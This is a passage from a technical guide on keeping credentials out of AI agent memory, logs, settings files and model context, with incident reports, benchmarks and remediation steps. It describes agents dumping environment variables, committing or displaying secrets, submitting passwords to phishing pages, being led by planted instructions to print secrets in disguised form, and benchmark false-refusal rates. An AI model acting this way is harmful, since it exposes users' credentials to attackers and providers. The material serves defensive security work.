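That change affects web requests, because Go's standard HTTP client writes each request from a goroutine that belongs to the network connection. The goroutine is protected if the connection was opened in secret mode, but if the request reuses a connection that ordinary code opened earlier, the goroutine copies the header into an unprotected buffer. Wrapping a request in Do is therefore not enough unless the runtime also controls its connection pool. *Go feature*, an explanation for programmers, says the package is mainly for people who write cryptographic libraries, and it suits their short, self-contained calculations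 much better.

Ordinary Go code can't erase credentials as thoroughly. *secret* (2026), a separate package written for an AI agent, keeps each credential in a block of bytes that it can overwrite. Copies of the credential object share those bytes, so one call wipes them for every copy. But to fill in an Authorization header, the agent has to call the package's Expose function, which returns an ordinary string that the wipe doesn't erase. The package's documentation therefore describes wiping as best-effort only.

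### Python and JavaScript: strings that no one can overwrite

Strings in Python and JavaScript are immutable, so a program cannot change one after creating it. Assigning an empty string to a variable that held a token changes what the variable refers to but leaves the token in memory. Python's standard implementation usually frees a string as soon as nothing refers to it, but does not erase its contents. Some Python programmers overwrite the string's memory directly through a low-level interface. This is dangerous because Python may share one string between unrelated parts of a program, and a later release may arrange strings differently in memory.

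JavaScript engines also move strings. V8, the engine in Node.js, first puts most new objects in a small area of memory. When that area fills up, V8 copies out the objects still in use. It can move a token twice this way if the program keeps it for a while, and each old copy remains until V8 reuses the space.

A program can overwrite a bytearray in Python or a Buffer in Node.js. These work well for reading a key from a file and passing it to an encryption function that accepts bytes. But converting the bytes to text creates an immutable string, which the program can't overwrite. Slicing a bytearray also copies part of it. Letting a bytearray grow can leave old blocks in memory, so it should be the right size from the start.

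A native module, written in C or Rust and loaded into the program, can hold credentials in guarded buffers like memguard's. But if it returns the token as a string, that string is a new copy in the language's heap. To avoid this, the module has to make the whole request itself, including the header and the TLS encryption, and return only the response. The program then can't use the service's usual Python or JavaScript library.

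### Java and .NET

Java's strings are immutable too, so many Java security functions accept passwords as character arrays, which the program can overwrite. But the garbage collector may already have moved the array, leaving an old copy behind. Storing the credential outside the garbage-collected heap avoids this problem, but Java's HTTP clients take header values as strings, so sending the credential in a header still creates a copy that the program cannot overwrite.

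.NET programs can protect keys well by storing them in a byte array that the garbage collector won't move and erasing it with CryptographicOperations.ZeroMemory, a wipe that the compiler won't remove. Microsoft advises against using SecureString, an older .NET type, in new code. SecureString doesn't encrypt its contents on systems other than Windows, and most programs have to convert it to an ordinary string before they can use it.

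### One bearer token on its way into a header

Suppose a Python runtime keeps a GitHub token encrypted in a native module and sends requests with Python's standard HTTP client, which the popular requests library also uses underneath. For one call over HTTP/1.1, the token goes through these copies:

| Copy | What creates it | Can the runtime's author wipe it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plaintext in a guarded buffer | The native module | Yes |
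| 2. The token as a Python string | The native module, on returning it | No |
| 3. "Bearer " joined to the token | The runtime | No |
| 4. The same text converted to bytes | The HTTP client | No |
| 5. The complete Authorization line | The HTTP client | No |
| 6. All the headers joined into one message | The HTTP client | No |
| 7. The message in the TLS library's buffer | The TLS library | No, but encryption normally overwrites it |

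The author controls one of the seven copies. The last of the other six normally disappears during encryption, and the kernel then receives only ciphertext, unlike in the 2004 experiment. The other five remain on the heap, so 600 calls an hour leave 3,000 unwiped copies, compared with 1,200 if each call left only two. Python will reuse much of that memory quickly, but the author can't rely on the timing.

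The developer can remove copies 2 and 3 by building the header value in a bytearray, passing it straight to the standard client and wiping it afterwards. Copies 4 to 6 still appear, and a redirect or retry can produce another set. With the requests library, the response object also refers back to the request that produced it, including its headers. If the agent stores the response, Python can't free copy 3.

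HTTP basic authentication joins the username and password, then converts the result to Base64, which anyone can reverse. This adds at least two more copies of the password, and a search for the password will miss the Base64 copy.

### When to use another process instead

Wiping is worth the effort where the runtime's author controls every step. The wrapping key is the best example, because native code can create it, use it and wipe it without turning it into a string. A Rust runtime can also wipe tokens this way if its author writes or modifies the code that builds the headers.

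In Python, JavaScript, Java or .NET, trying to erase the remaining copies of a bearer token soon takes more effort than it is worth. If the tokens have narrow permissions, the runtime runs only trusted code, and its crash dumps stay on the machine, the developer can reasonably wipe the guarded buffer and leave the other copies in memory. If a token gives access to valuable data, or the runtime loads add-ons written by strangers, it is better to keep the token in a credential broker, a separate process that adds the authorization header to the runtime's requests.

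The broker's HTTP library will make copies too, but the broker is a small program that runs no add-ons and holds no conversation. The operator can also restart it regularly without interrupting the agent's work for long. Restarting eventually gets rid of the copies that no wipe could reach, because Linux clears a page before giving it to another program. Linux may not clear the page when the old process exits, though, so an image of the whole machine's memory may still contain the token for a while.

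## Keeping credentials out of logs, traces and settings files

A runtime can lock, encrypt and wipe the buffer that holds a token and still leak the token by writing it to a log. Logs are also copied to more places than memory is, because operators send them to monitoring services, back them up and attach them to support tickets.

### How programs print what they protect

The simplest leak is a debugging line that prints a whole object. Python's data classes and Rust's standard debug format print every field by default, so a developer who logs an account record to see which service it belongs to also logs its token.

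Error messages leak tokens too. Telegram puts a bot's token in the URL of every request, and Python's requests library includes the URL in the error it raises when a server rejects a call. Axios, a popular HTTP client for JavaScript, attaches the request's headers to its error objects, so logging the error can log the Authorization header.

Many HTTP clients also have a debug mode that prints all headers. If someone left it on for a day in the example runtime, the log would contain 14,400 Authorization headers, covering all 50 tokens. Python's standard client prints these lines directly instead of using Python's logging system, so logging filters don't apply to them. If a tool prints such lines, they can also reach the model.

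Passwords in command lines are exposed in several places. On most Linux systems, any user can see the command line of any running process. Shells save typed commands in a history file, and an agent's trace includes the commands it ran.

Telemetry, the usage data a program sends to its developer or operator, is a bigger risk in agents than in most software because it may include whole prompts and tool calls. In July 2026 a researcher gave Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, a project with fake credentials in a configuration file. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) reports that when the agent read the file, it sent the credentials unredacted to the model and included them in a session archive bound for xAI's storage. Grok Build also uploaded the whole repository, even with the "Improve the model" setting turned off, because that setting only controlled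 training. xAI later stopped the uploads with a change on its servers.

### The commands that Claude Code saved

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in a file called *.claude/settings.local.json* in the project folder. The rule often contains the exact command, including any password in it:

`Bash(PGPASSWORD=summer2026 psql -h db.example.com -U agent)`

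In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported finding 104,185 copies of this file in public GitHub repositories. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, 1,122 of them, about 1%, held at least one real secret. Those 1,122 files contained 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys. Apiiro found another 1,160 in older versions of the file, in settings files that teams share on purpose, and in saved chat transcripts, for a total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked, but one organization confirmed that its key was live.

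Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets because good tools for that already existed, and that the team was looking into ways to prevent the problem. Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when it creates it, so Cherny thought people had created the exposed files by hand and committed them. Cherny also recommended auto mode, which doesn't rely on saved rules, but agreed with a reader that the same exposure could happen there.

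The evidence only partly supports this explanation. Claude Code adds the ignore rule to the developer's personal Git settings, so the rule does not travel with the project. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains that the rule doesn't cover a copy of the project on another machine or a folder that becomes a repository later. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file. This shows that the agent took part in those commits, though a person may have told it to include everything.

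Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports a larger count, published on November 9 by GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked secrets. GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 repositories, and 5,343 of the credentials (17%) worked when it detected them. The total is much higher than Apiiro's because GitGuardian counted everything pushed to GitHub since January 2025, including files that people had since deleted. GitGuardian also examined about 3,000 occurrences and found that each secret was in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt produces, so Claude Code almost certainly wrote those rules, whoever committed the files.

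Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian did not know why.

The files also spread beyond GitHub. TechTalks reports that 428 of the npm packages in the scan described earlier contained the settings file, and about one file in 13 had live credentials. GitGuardian found 613 secrets in public Docker images, and one Cloudflare token appeared in 559 versions of the same image. Deleting the file from the project does not remove it from these packages or images.

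A rule can store a pattern instead of an exact command. Anthropic's documentation gives the example `Bash(npm run test *)`, which allows any command that starts with `npm run test`. This keeps the rest of the command out of the file, but a pattern as broad as `curl *` would let an attacker using prompt injection send data anywhere without triggering a permission prompt. Keeping the password out of the command is safer.

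### Types that refuse to print

A redacting wrapper is a data type that holds a secret and prints something harmless in its place. Here is a small one in Python:

```python
class Secret:
    __slots__ = ("_value",)

    def __init__(self, value):
        self._value = value

    def __repr__(self):
        return "Secret(***)"

    def __reduce__(self):
        raise TypeError("secrets cannot be serialized")

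    def expose(self):
        return self._value

token = Secret("ghp_example")
print(token)                         # Secret(***)
print({"token": token})              # {'token': Secret(***)}

header = "Bearer " + token.expose()
print(header)                        # Bearer ghp_example
```

Python calls `__repr__` when it prints the object, alone or inside a larger structure. The `__reduce__` method blocks pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file, and the standard JSON encoder already rejects unknown types. If a developer puts the wrapper in a header without calling `expose`, GitHub receives "Bearer Secret(***)" and rejects the login, so the mistake is easy to notice and leaks nothing.

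The last line prints the token because `header` is an ordinary string. The wrapper cannot protect a value after `expose` returns it, and every authenticated request needs that call. An HTTP client in debug mode will therefore still print the header. The wrapper is still useful because a developer can search the code for `expose` and review each place that handles the plain value. Ideally there is only one, in the function that sends requests.

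A token can also leak before the program has put it in a wrapper. Pydantic, a Python library for checking structured data, offers a wrapper called SecretStr. But if the input lacks a required field, Pydantic's error message shows part or all of the raw input, which may include the token. Developers can turn this off with a setting.

In Go, the standard printing functions do not call a type's own formatting method on a private field of a struct, so if the wrapper is just a renamed string, printing the struct shows the secret. Storing the secret behind a pointer avoids this, because Go then prints a memory address.

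Rust's secrecy library also wipes the secret from memory, but it has the same limit as the Python example once the program has exposed the value.

### Why pattern filters miss ordinary passwords

A filter catches some of the credentials that wrappers miss by checking text just before the program writes it. The most common kind looks for known credential formats. For example, a classic GitHub token is "ghp_" followed by 36 letters and digits, so a filter can recognize it with few false alarms.

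A database password has no such format. Many filters therefore also look for strings that seem random, using a measure called entropy:

*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the string's characters that are *i*. A random 40-character token typically scores nearly 5 bits per character. The password "summer2026" scores 2.92, and the word "authorization" scores 3.09. A threshold low enough to catch this password would also flag "authorization", which appears in the header of almost every request.

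Of the 1,122 files with secrets in Apiiro's results, the scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Together they caught 907, or 81%, and both missed the other 215. The share of individual secrets they missed may be higher, since a scanner needed to find only one secret to flag a file. According to Cybernews, both tools mostly missed passwords typed after `PGPASSWORD=` or `mysql -p`. Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later* (2025) reports that passwords and other secrets without a standard format made up more than half of the leaks GitGuardian detected.

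Encoding also hides a secret from a filter. The Base64 in HTTP basic authentication encodes three bytes at a time, so the output for the same password depends on the length of the username before it:

- `agent:summer2026` becomes `YWdlbnQ6c3VtbWVyMjAyNg==`
- `bot:summer2026` becomes `Ym90OnN1bW1lcjIwMjY=`

A filter that looks for a password in Base64 has to search for three versions of it, one for each position where the password can start within a group of three bytes.

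Programs also split secrets between blocks of text, so a filter that checks each block separately can miss them. If the blocks are 4,096 characters long, a 40-character token has about a 1% chance of being split. When text arrives a few characters at a time, as model output usually does, nearly every token is split. The filter can solve this by holding back the last 39 characters until more text arrives. Line breaks inside a long key need separate handling.

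### Matching against the runtime's own secrets

A runtime holds its credentials in memory, so it can search logs, traces and settings files for those exact values. GitHub Actions does this when it replaces registered secrets with asterisks in its logs. Exact matching works as well for a password such as "summer2026" as it does for a random token.

However, the filter needs all the secrets to compare against. If it keeps the example runtime's 50 credentials in memory as plain text, the runtime loses most of the benefit of decrypting them just in time.

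Keyed hashes avoid this. When the runtime loads a credential, it stores the length and this value:

*tag = HMAC(k, credential)*

HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key. To check for a 40-character token, the filter hashes characters 1 to 40 of the log text, then 2 to 41, and so on, and compares each result with the token's stored HMAC. If the credentials have ten different lengths, a log of a million characters needs about ten million hashes, which take five seconds at half a microsecond each. A faster rolling hash, which updates as the window moves by one character, can rule out nearly all positions first.

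An attacker who copies the process's memory gets both *k* and the tags and can use them to test guesses at the credentials. A random 40-character token is still safe because there are too many possibilities to try, but the attacker would soon guess a weak password like "summer2026". The operator can prevent this by replacing weak passwords with random ones.

Filtering a very short secret can expose it. If a PIN is 2026, the filter will also remove the year from every 2026 date, and anyone who reads the log can work out the PIN from the gaps. The runtime should reject such short values at registration and keep them out of logs in other ways.

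Exact matching can't find credentials that the runtime has never seen, such as a password a user pastes into the chat, so it is best to use both kinds of filter.

| Text in the log | Pattern filter | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|
| A GitHub token the runtime holds | Finds it | Finds it |
| `PGPASSWORD=summer2026` | Usually misses it | Finds it if the runtime holds the password |
| The same password in Base64 | Usually misses it | Finds it only if the filter also searches for encoded forms |
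| A token split between two writes | Misses it unless the filter holds text back | Misses it unless the filter holds text back |
| A new token from a login exchange | Finds it if the format is known | Finds it once the runtime has registered it |
| An unknown password pasted by a user | Usually misses it | Misses it |

### Old traces in the Cursor breach

On November 13, 2026, Cursor, which makes the AI code editor of the same name, described how attackers had used credentials from old traces. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarizes the account.

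Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for others, and Fireworks exposed the key. The attacker used it to copy data from a storage area that the two companies shared. The data included traces of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Some traces contained unredacted credentials, which gave the attacker access to online services that Cursor used. Those services held archived source code, some customer support data and more credentials that users had sent to support.

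On October 29 the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put a tampered version of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the extension tried to give the attacker a lasting login to each machine and sent back the names, though not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials.

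The exposed credentials belonged to fewer than 0.01% of customers, so even a few missed secrets can be enough for an attacker. Most of the traces dated from the year before the breach. If Cursor had deleted traces after 90 days, most of them would have been gone before the attacker could steal them. Expired credentials would have been useless to the attacker even if stolen.

In another case, described by 一色 in *Claude Code「今後確認しない」の意外なワナ*, a coding agent at Together AI, which also runs AI models for customers, committed a credential to a public repository. An automated scan caught the mistake and the company reversed the commit, but someone had already copied the credential. They used it to download stored customer prompts, then searched the prompts for more credentials and tried five that they found, all of them decoys that a security company had planted.

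### What to do first

The most useful step is to stop the value at its source, because a filter can't miss a secret that never reaches it.

1. **Stop the value at its source.** Wrap credentials as soon as the program receives them, and unwrap them in as few places as possible. Turn off header logging in production. Log a credential's name and version instead of its value. Keep passwords out of commands by letting the program read them from a secrets manager or an environment variable, although an agent that can run shell commands may be able to read the variable.

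2. **Filter before writing.** Run the filter inside the runtime, before text reaches the disk or a monitoring service. For telemetry, it is safer to list the fields to keep, such as the tool's name, duration and result code, than to list the ones to remove. If the filter fails, drop the entry.

3. **Block settings files from repositories.** GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends adding the file to each project's own ignore list, so that the rule travels with the project. GitLab can also reject any push that adds the file, but this does not affect copies that Git already tracks, so those have to go first.

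4. **Restrict and expire traces.** Treat them as if they contained passwords. Give access to few people, set a deletion date, and apply the same date to copies that outside companies hold.

5. **Rotate anything found.** Replace the credential first and clean up the files afterwards. Deleting a file leaves the secret in Git's history and in other people's copies, and the service will accept it until someone revokes it.

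Replacing stolen keys quickly can limit the losses. The security company Wiz traced two cases in which attackers stole keys from AI platforms. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the attackers tested the keys within 30 minutes but began heavy use only four days later in one case and seven in the other. That heavy use cost more than $100,000 in total at list prices, and replacing the keys even a day or two after the theft would have avoided most of it.

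A replacement credential should not pass through an agent's chat. In *Security Issue* (2026), a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user describes asking an agent to help replace credentials that had been written into a settings file. The agent generated a new production secret with a shell command and displayed it in the chat, which saved it in the user's history.

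## Keeping credentials out of the model's context

When an agent displays a secret in the chat, the secret enters the user's history. The runtime also sends it to the company that runs the model, because the chat is part of the model context.

A tool can cause the same leak by printing a credential. Suppose the runtime keeps a GitHub token sealed in memory, decrypts it into a locked buffer for one call, and wipes the buffer afterwards. The tool that receives the token has a leftover debugging statement that prints it. The runtime adds the tool's output to the trace and the next prompt, which sends the token to another company even though the memory protection worked.

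Most runtimes resend the whole conversation on every call, so a token that enters it just before the fourth of 40 calls reaches the provider 37 times. Some runtimes use a router, a service that spreads requests over several companies that run models, so the copies can reach more than one company. Many runtimes also have the model summarize older messages in long conversations, and the summary may include another copy of the token.

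### Skills that print their tokens

Chen and colleagues measured how often agent skills leak credentials. In February 2026 they drew a random 10% sample, 17,022 skills, from a marketplace called SkillsMP. They used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow the sample to 3,156 skills, which they ran in a sandbox.

The researchers ran each skill in Claude Code three times on an ordinary task and three times on material with a planted instruction. They put fake keys in its environment variables, settings files and arguments, and gave the keys a marker unique to that skill so they could recognize them in network traffic, files or printed output. They looked more closely at any skill that exposed a key in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the runs with a planted instruction.

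Three reviewers compared the remaining 1,427 skills with their descriptions. In 907 cases the behavior matched the description, as when a skill sent an API key to the service that issued it. The other 520, or 3.1% of the full sample, leaked credentials. The reviewers attributed 437 of these to carelessness and 83 to malice.

The 520 skills had 1,708 separate issues, of which 1,371 came from carelessness. Debug logging and similar output accounted for 1,007 of these (73.5%). This output becomes part of the prompt, so anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to get a token by asking what the tool printed.

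Chen and colleagues report that 481 of the 520 skills (92.5%) become exploitable while they run, and that 466 (89.6%) leak during normal use without special privileges. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their sandbox results, where 237 skills needed a planted instruction to leak and only the other 283 (54%) leaked in at least two ordinary runs. The 54% figure is probably the better estimate for an agent that never encounters an attacker.

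Checking only a skill's code before installing it would miss many of these leaks. For 397 of the 520 skills, the reviewers had to read the written instructions and the code together. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's credential to a function that forwards whatever it receives to an undisclosed address. The study probably missed some leaks too, because its code analysis could not follow a credential from one variable to another.

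### When the model gives the password to the wrong site

An agent can leak a password even when its tools work correctly, because a model that has the password in context can type it into a web page. *CredLeakBench*, published in October 2026, measures this kind of disclosure, which is ordinary phishing. The researchers gave seven models account details for 15 fictional services, along with tools for opening pages and submitting forms. They counted a leak only when an agent submitted some of those details to a page that wasn't authorized to receive them.

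In the directed setting, the user supplies a link and asks the agent to log in. In the autonomous setting, the agent sorts an inbox that contains one phishing email, without being asked to log in to anything. Each phishing case has a matching genuine case. If the agent submits no form in the genuine case, the benchmark counts a false refusal, even if the agent never openly refused.

| Model | Directed: leaked | Directed: false refusal | Autonomous: leaked | Autonomous: false refusal |
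|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked in 76.7% of directed cases. The two settings are different tasks, so Opus 4.8's lower leak rate in the second comes from its tendency to avoid logging in, not from a defence.

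The directed figure also covers two different mistakes. Opus 4.8 gave details to a misspelled domain in 9.4% of the 32 cases of that type, and submitted them to the correct domain over an unencrypted connection in 90.6% of another 32. The unencrypted connection accounts for about 29 of its 80 leaks. In those cases the password goes to the right company, but an eavesdropper on the network could read it.

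Telling the model the official domain and asking it to compare domains cut GPT-5-mini's directed leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4%, but models that made the comparison still accepted unencrypted connections. A few lines of ordinary code can check both the domain and the encryption every time, provided the code submits the password instead of the model. The model can then work with a placeholder and never see the real password. Filtering tool output would not have prevented the leaks in this benchmark, because the agents were supposed to have the credentials.

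### Two million prompts with fake keys

An operator normally can't find out who reads a prompt once it has left the runtime. The security company Dragos tested this with canary credentials, unique fake credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos seeded two million prompts with them and found breaches at three providers, stolen prompts, and ignored privacy settings.

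The prompts were sent between July and November 2026. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each secret was in only one request to one provider, so any use of it identified the route it had taken. These canaries included web addresses, links to private repositories and AWS keys. The keys belonged to an empty AWS account, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

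The most serious finding was that attackers were stealing data from at least three companies that host models. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post that quotes Moore, dates the first theft to mid-July and the largest to late October, when attackers took "a couple hundred" AWS keys. All three companies learned of their breaches from Dragos. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, which suggests the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived.

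The attackers tried some keys within hours. They listed storage, searched AWS's secret stores for more credentials, and tried to turn on AI models and create their own user accounts. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports tens of thousands of API calls in total. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems as the bait, so the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too.

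Resellers on one marketplace for model access could read and keep customers' prompts through standard logging, without having to break in. Moore identified the resellers responsible by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers and noting which secrets somebody later used.

Many providers offer Zero Data Retention, a setting under which they should not routinely store a prompt after processing it. Requests with this setting were among those stolen in two of the three breaches. The setting also did little to stop providers from passing prompts on. According to UA.News, systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret web addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models from July through October, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. The same happened with requests sent through some US hosts that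 resold these models. Moore's explanation, reported by Cybernews, is that a privacy setting binds only the first service that receives a request.

A visit to a web address is weaker evidence than the use of a key, since an automated system might open every link it processes. The visit still proves that the prompt reached that system, and some visits came months after the only request that contained the address.

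A couple of hundred stolen keys out of nearly two million prompts is about 0.01%. That is a minimum, because Dragos learned that a key had been stolen only when somebody used it. The rate also depends heavily on which hosts Dragos chose to test, so it can't be applied to a runtime that uses a single large provider directly.

OpenRouter, a large router that passes requests to many of these hosts, describes its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It dropped three providers, notified customers who might be affected, and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. The tests found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

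OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed by December 1. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that these companies have published accounts of incidents but does not connect those incidents to the removals. According to the companies' accounts, the cause at Together AI was a repository credential that its coding agent had made public. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was processing live requests. A routing mistake at Novita sent some customers' requests to another company's API for more than five months.

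Routers can also steal credentials, because they handle requests as readable text. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes a separate study from April 2026 in which 17 free routers used AWS canary keys that had passed through them. One router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose private key the researchers had planted.

### Removing credentials from variables and readable files

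An agent can't print a credential it can't read. Many agents can read far more than they need, often because someone told them where to look.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case found by NordLayer, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents. A test engineer asked a coding agent to review software changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a GitLab token in a settings file that also held production passwords and credentials for two internal systems. The agent read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, and each time its contents went to an outside AI service. When the agent later used a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it printed all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It recommended replacing the credentials only after that.

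Storing the GitLab token separately would have kept the other passwords out of those ten sessions. Giving the token to a small tool that fetches the changes would be better still, because the agent would never open a file containing a secret. Project instructions should name the tool instead of the file.

Forbidding the agent's file-reading tool from opening a settings file helps prevent accidental reads. It may not stop a script that the agent writes and runs, because the script opens files through the operating system. File permissions stop the script if the agent's commands run under a different user account from the one that owns the secrets. Running the commands in a container without the files that hold the secrets also works.

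These measures miss files that are created later. One skill in the study by Chen and colleagues wrote a private signing key in plaintext to the computer's shared temporary folder while packaging an app. Command-line programs for cloud services also tend to save login tokens in the user's home folder after the first login. An operator who removes secrets from the project folder can easily overlook files in these other locations.

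### Starting tools with a minimal environment

On most systems, a new process inherits the environment variables of the process that started it. If the example runtime keeps its 50 credentials in environment variables, every tool it starts receives all 50, and one command that lists the variables puts them all in the prompt.

The runtime can instead build a new environment for each tool. In Python it passes the complete list of variables when it starts the process:

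```python
import subprocess

def run_github_tool(args, token):
    return subprocess.run(
        ["/opt/tools/github", *args],
        env={
            "PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin",
            "HOME": "/var/empty",
            "GITHUB_TOKEN": token,
        },
        capture_output=True,
        text=True,
        timeout=30,
    )
```

The `env` argument limits the tool to three variables, only one of them secret, instead of letting it inherit every environment variable. As with telemetry, listing what to keep is safer than listing what to drop. A filter that drops names containing "KEY" or "TOKEN" would keep `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains a password.

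The empty home folder matters because a shell may run startup files from the user's home folder, and many developers set their API keys in those files. A tool can still find the real home folder in the system's list of users, so the empty folder prevents accidental leaks but does not replace file permissions.

On Linux, deleting an environment variable inside the runtime usually leaves it visible in `/proc/<pid>/environ`, which shows the environment the process started with. Other processes under the same account can normally read that file. Yama's restriction on attaching to other processes does not prevent this, but setting PR_SET_DUMPABLE to zero in the runtime blocks tools that lack administrator rights. It is cleaner never to give the runtime its credentials as environment variables.

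The minimal environment reduces the number of credentials the GitHub tool can leak from 50 to one, but the tool can still print the `GITHUB_TOKEN` it needs. A general-purpose shell tool should get no credentials, since the model decides what it runs.

### Scanning tool output before it joins the prompt

Chen and colleagues recommend that agent frameworks remove recognizable credentials from a tool's output before it reaches the model. The runtime can do this with the same pattern filters and exact matching it uses for logs, but the order of steps matters.

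The runtime should scan the output as soon as it captures it, before saving the trace. It should scan error output too, since many programs print debugging lines there. Runtimes also shorten long outputs to save space in the prompt, and they have to do this after the scan. If the runtime cuts a 40-character token after 30 characters and then scans, exact matching will miss the remaining 30 characters.

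When the scan finds a credential, the runtime can replace it with a label such as "[GitHub token removed]". The model can then still use the rest of the output, and the user can see that a tool is leaking. The runtime should also raise an alert, because the tool will print the token again on the next call.

Removing a credential from a tool's output breaks the task if a later step needs it. For example, a login tool may print a new session token that the agent has to pass to a second tool. The runtime then has to save the token and give the model a placeholder.

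Scanning works well against forgotten debugging lines, which were the most common problem in the skills study. Of the 520 leaking skills, 394 exposed credentials through printed output. Scanning does not stop the 68 that sent credentials straight to an attacker over the network, because those values never pass through the output.

Filtering is also weak against prompt injection. If planted text persuades the agent to print a settings file backwards, or with a space after every character, neither kind of filter is likely to recognize the secrets, but the model can easily recover the original text. An agent that controls a browser may also take a screenshot of a settings page that shows an API key, and a scanner that reads only text will miss the key.

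A second scan can check the complete request just before it is sent to the provider. This catches credentials in places that a tool scan doesn't cover, such as a pasted configuration file or the project's standing instructions. After the Dragos test, Moore recommended this kind of filtering. The earlier scan is still necessary because the secret may already be in the trace by the time the second scan runs.

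### Asking for secrets outside the chat

Users paste credentials into the chat because the agent asks for them, or because they see no other way to provide them. A runtime can offer a separate way to enter them. When an agent needs a new API key, the runtime opens its own password field, saves the value in the secret store and tells the model only that a credential called "weather-service" is available. If the service supports it, the user can instead log in on the service's own page, and the runtime receives a token directly.

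Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers. A tool server can ask the user for information during a task, which the protocol calls elicitation. In form mode, the user fills in a form that the agent's own software displays, so the answers pass through the runtime. Since November 2025 the specification has also had a URL mode, and it forbids servers to request passwords, API keys or similar secrets through a form. They have to use URL mode, which works as follows:

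1. The tool server sends the runtime a web address and a short explanation of why it needs the user to visit.
2. The runtime shows the user the full address and asks for permission. It must not open the page before the user agrees.
3. The page opens in a browser that neither the runtime nor the model can read.
4. The user enters the credential, which goes directly to the tool server. The server stores it and links it to that user.
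5. The server can notify the runtime when this is finished, and the agent tries its task again.

The conversation then contains a web address and a record that the user agreed to open it. The credential is on the tool server, whose operator has to protect it.

The method carries a phishing risk. An attacker could start a request, send the resulting address to someone else and wait for that person to log in. Without an identity check, the server would then link the victim's account to the attacker's session. The specification therefore requires the server to verify that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request. This requirement cannot protect a user from a malicious tool server that sends them to a convincing fake page.

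The browser also has to be separate from any browser the agent controls. Otherwise the agent's next screenshot may show the key as the user types it. Users can still paste a password into the chat out of habit, and filters usually miss it.

### Rotating a secret that has entered the context

Once a credential has been in a prompt, the operator should treat it as stolen and rotate it. Deleting the message removes the credential from one conversation, but not from copies held by the provider, by any company to which the provider forwarded the request, or in backups of the trace. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem with published code, where developers removed exposed credentials from 107 repositories but the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of those projects.

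1. Revoke the old credential at the service that issued it, and create the replacement outside the chat. Attackers in the Dragos test tried some keys within hours, so this should not wait until someone has worked out how the leak happened.

2. Work out what else was in the same output. If a tool printed the whole environment, all the credentials in it need replacing, including those that nobody noticed at the time.

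3. Check the service's records for use of the old credential since the leak. Look for new users, keys and permissions as well. The attackers who took the AWS canaries tried to create their own accounts, and an account like that keeps working after the owner replaces the original key. They also searched for stored secrets, so any secret that the old credential could read may need replacing too.

4. End the session and start a new one. The runtime would otherwise keep sending the old conversation, and the model might try the old token again.

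5. Delete the stored transcript, any summary made from it and any notes that the agent saved for later sessions. Ask the provider to delete its copy if it offers that.

6. Fix the tool, file or instruction that exposed the credential before running the task again. NordLayer's coding agent repeated the same mistake in ten sessions because the project's instructions kept sending it to the same file.

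Operators who used outside model hosts during the Dragos test may have to replace credentials even if they see no sign of misuse. Network Security Magazine advises replacing every secret sent through such hosts since July 2026. If the runtime records which credentials its scans removed, and when, the operator can have fewer to replace. Without that record, the operator has to search old traces for secrets or replace every credential the agent could read.

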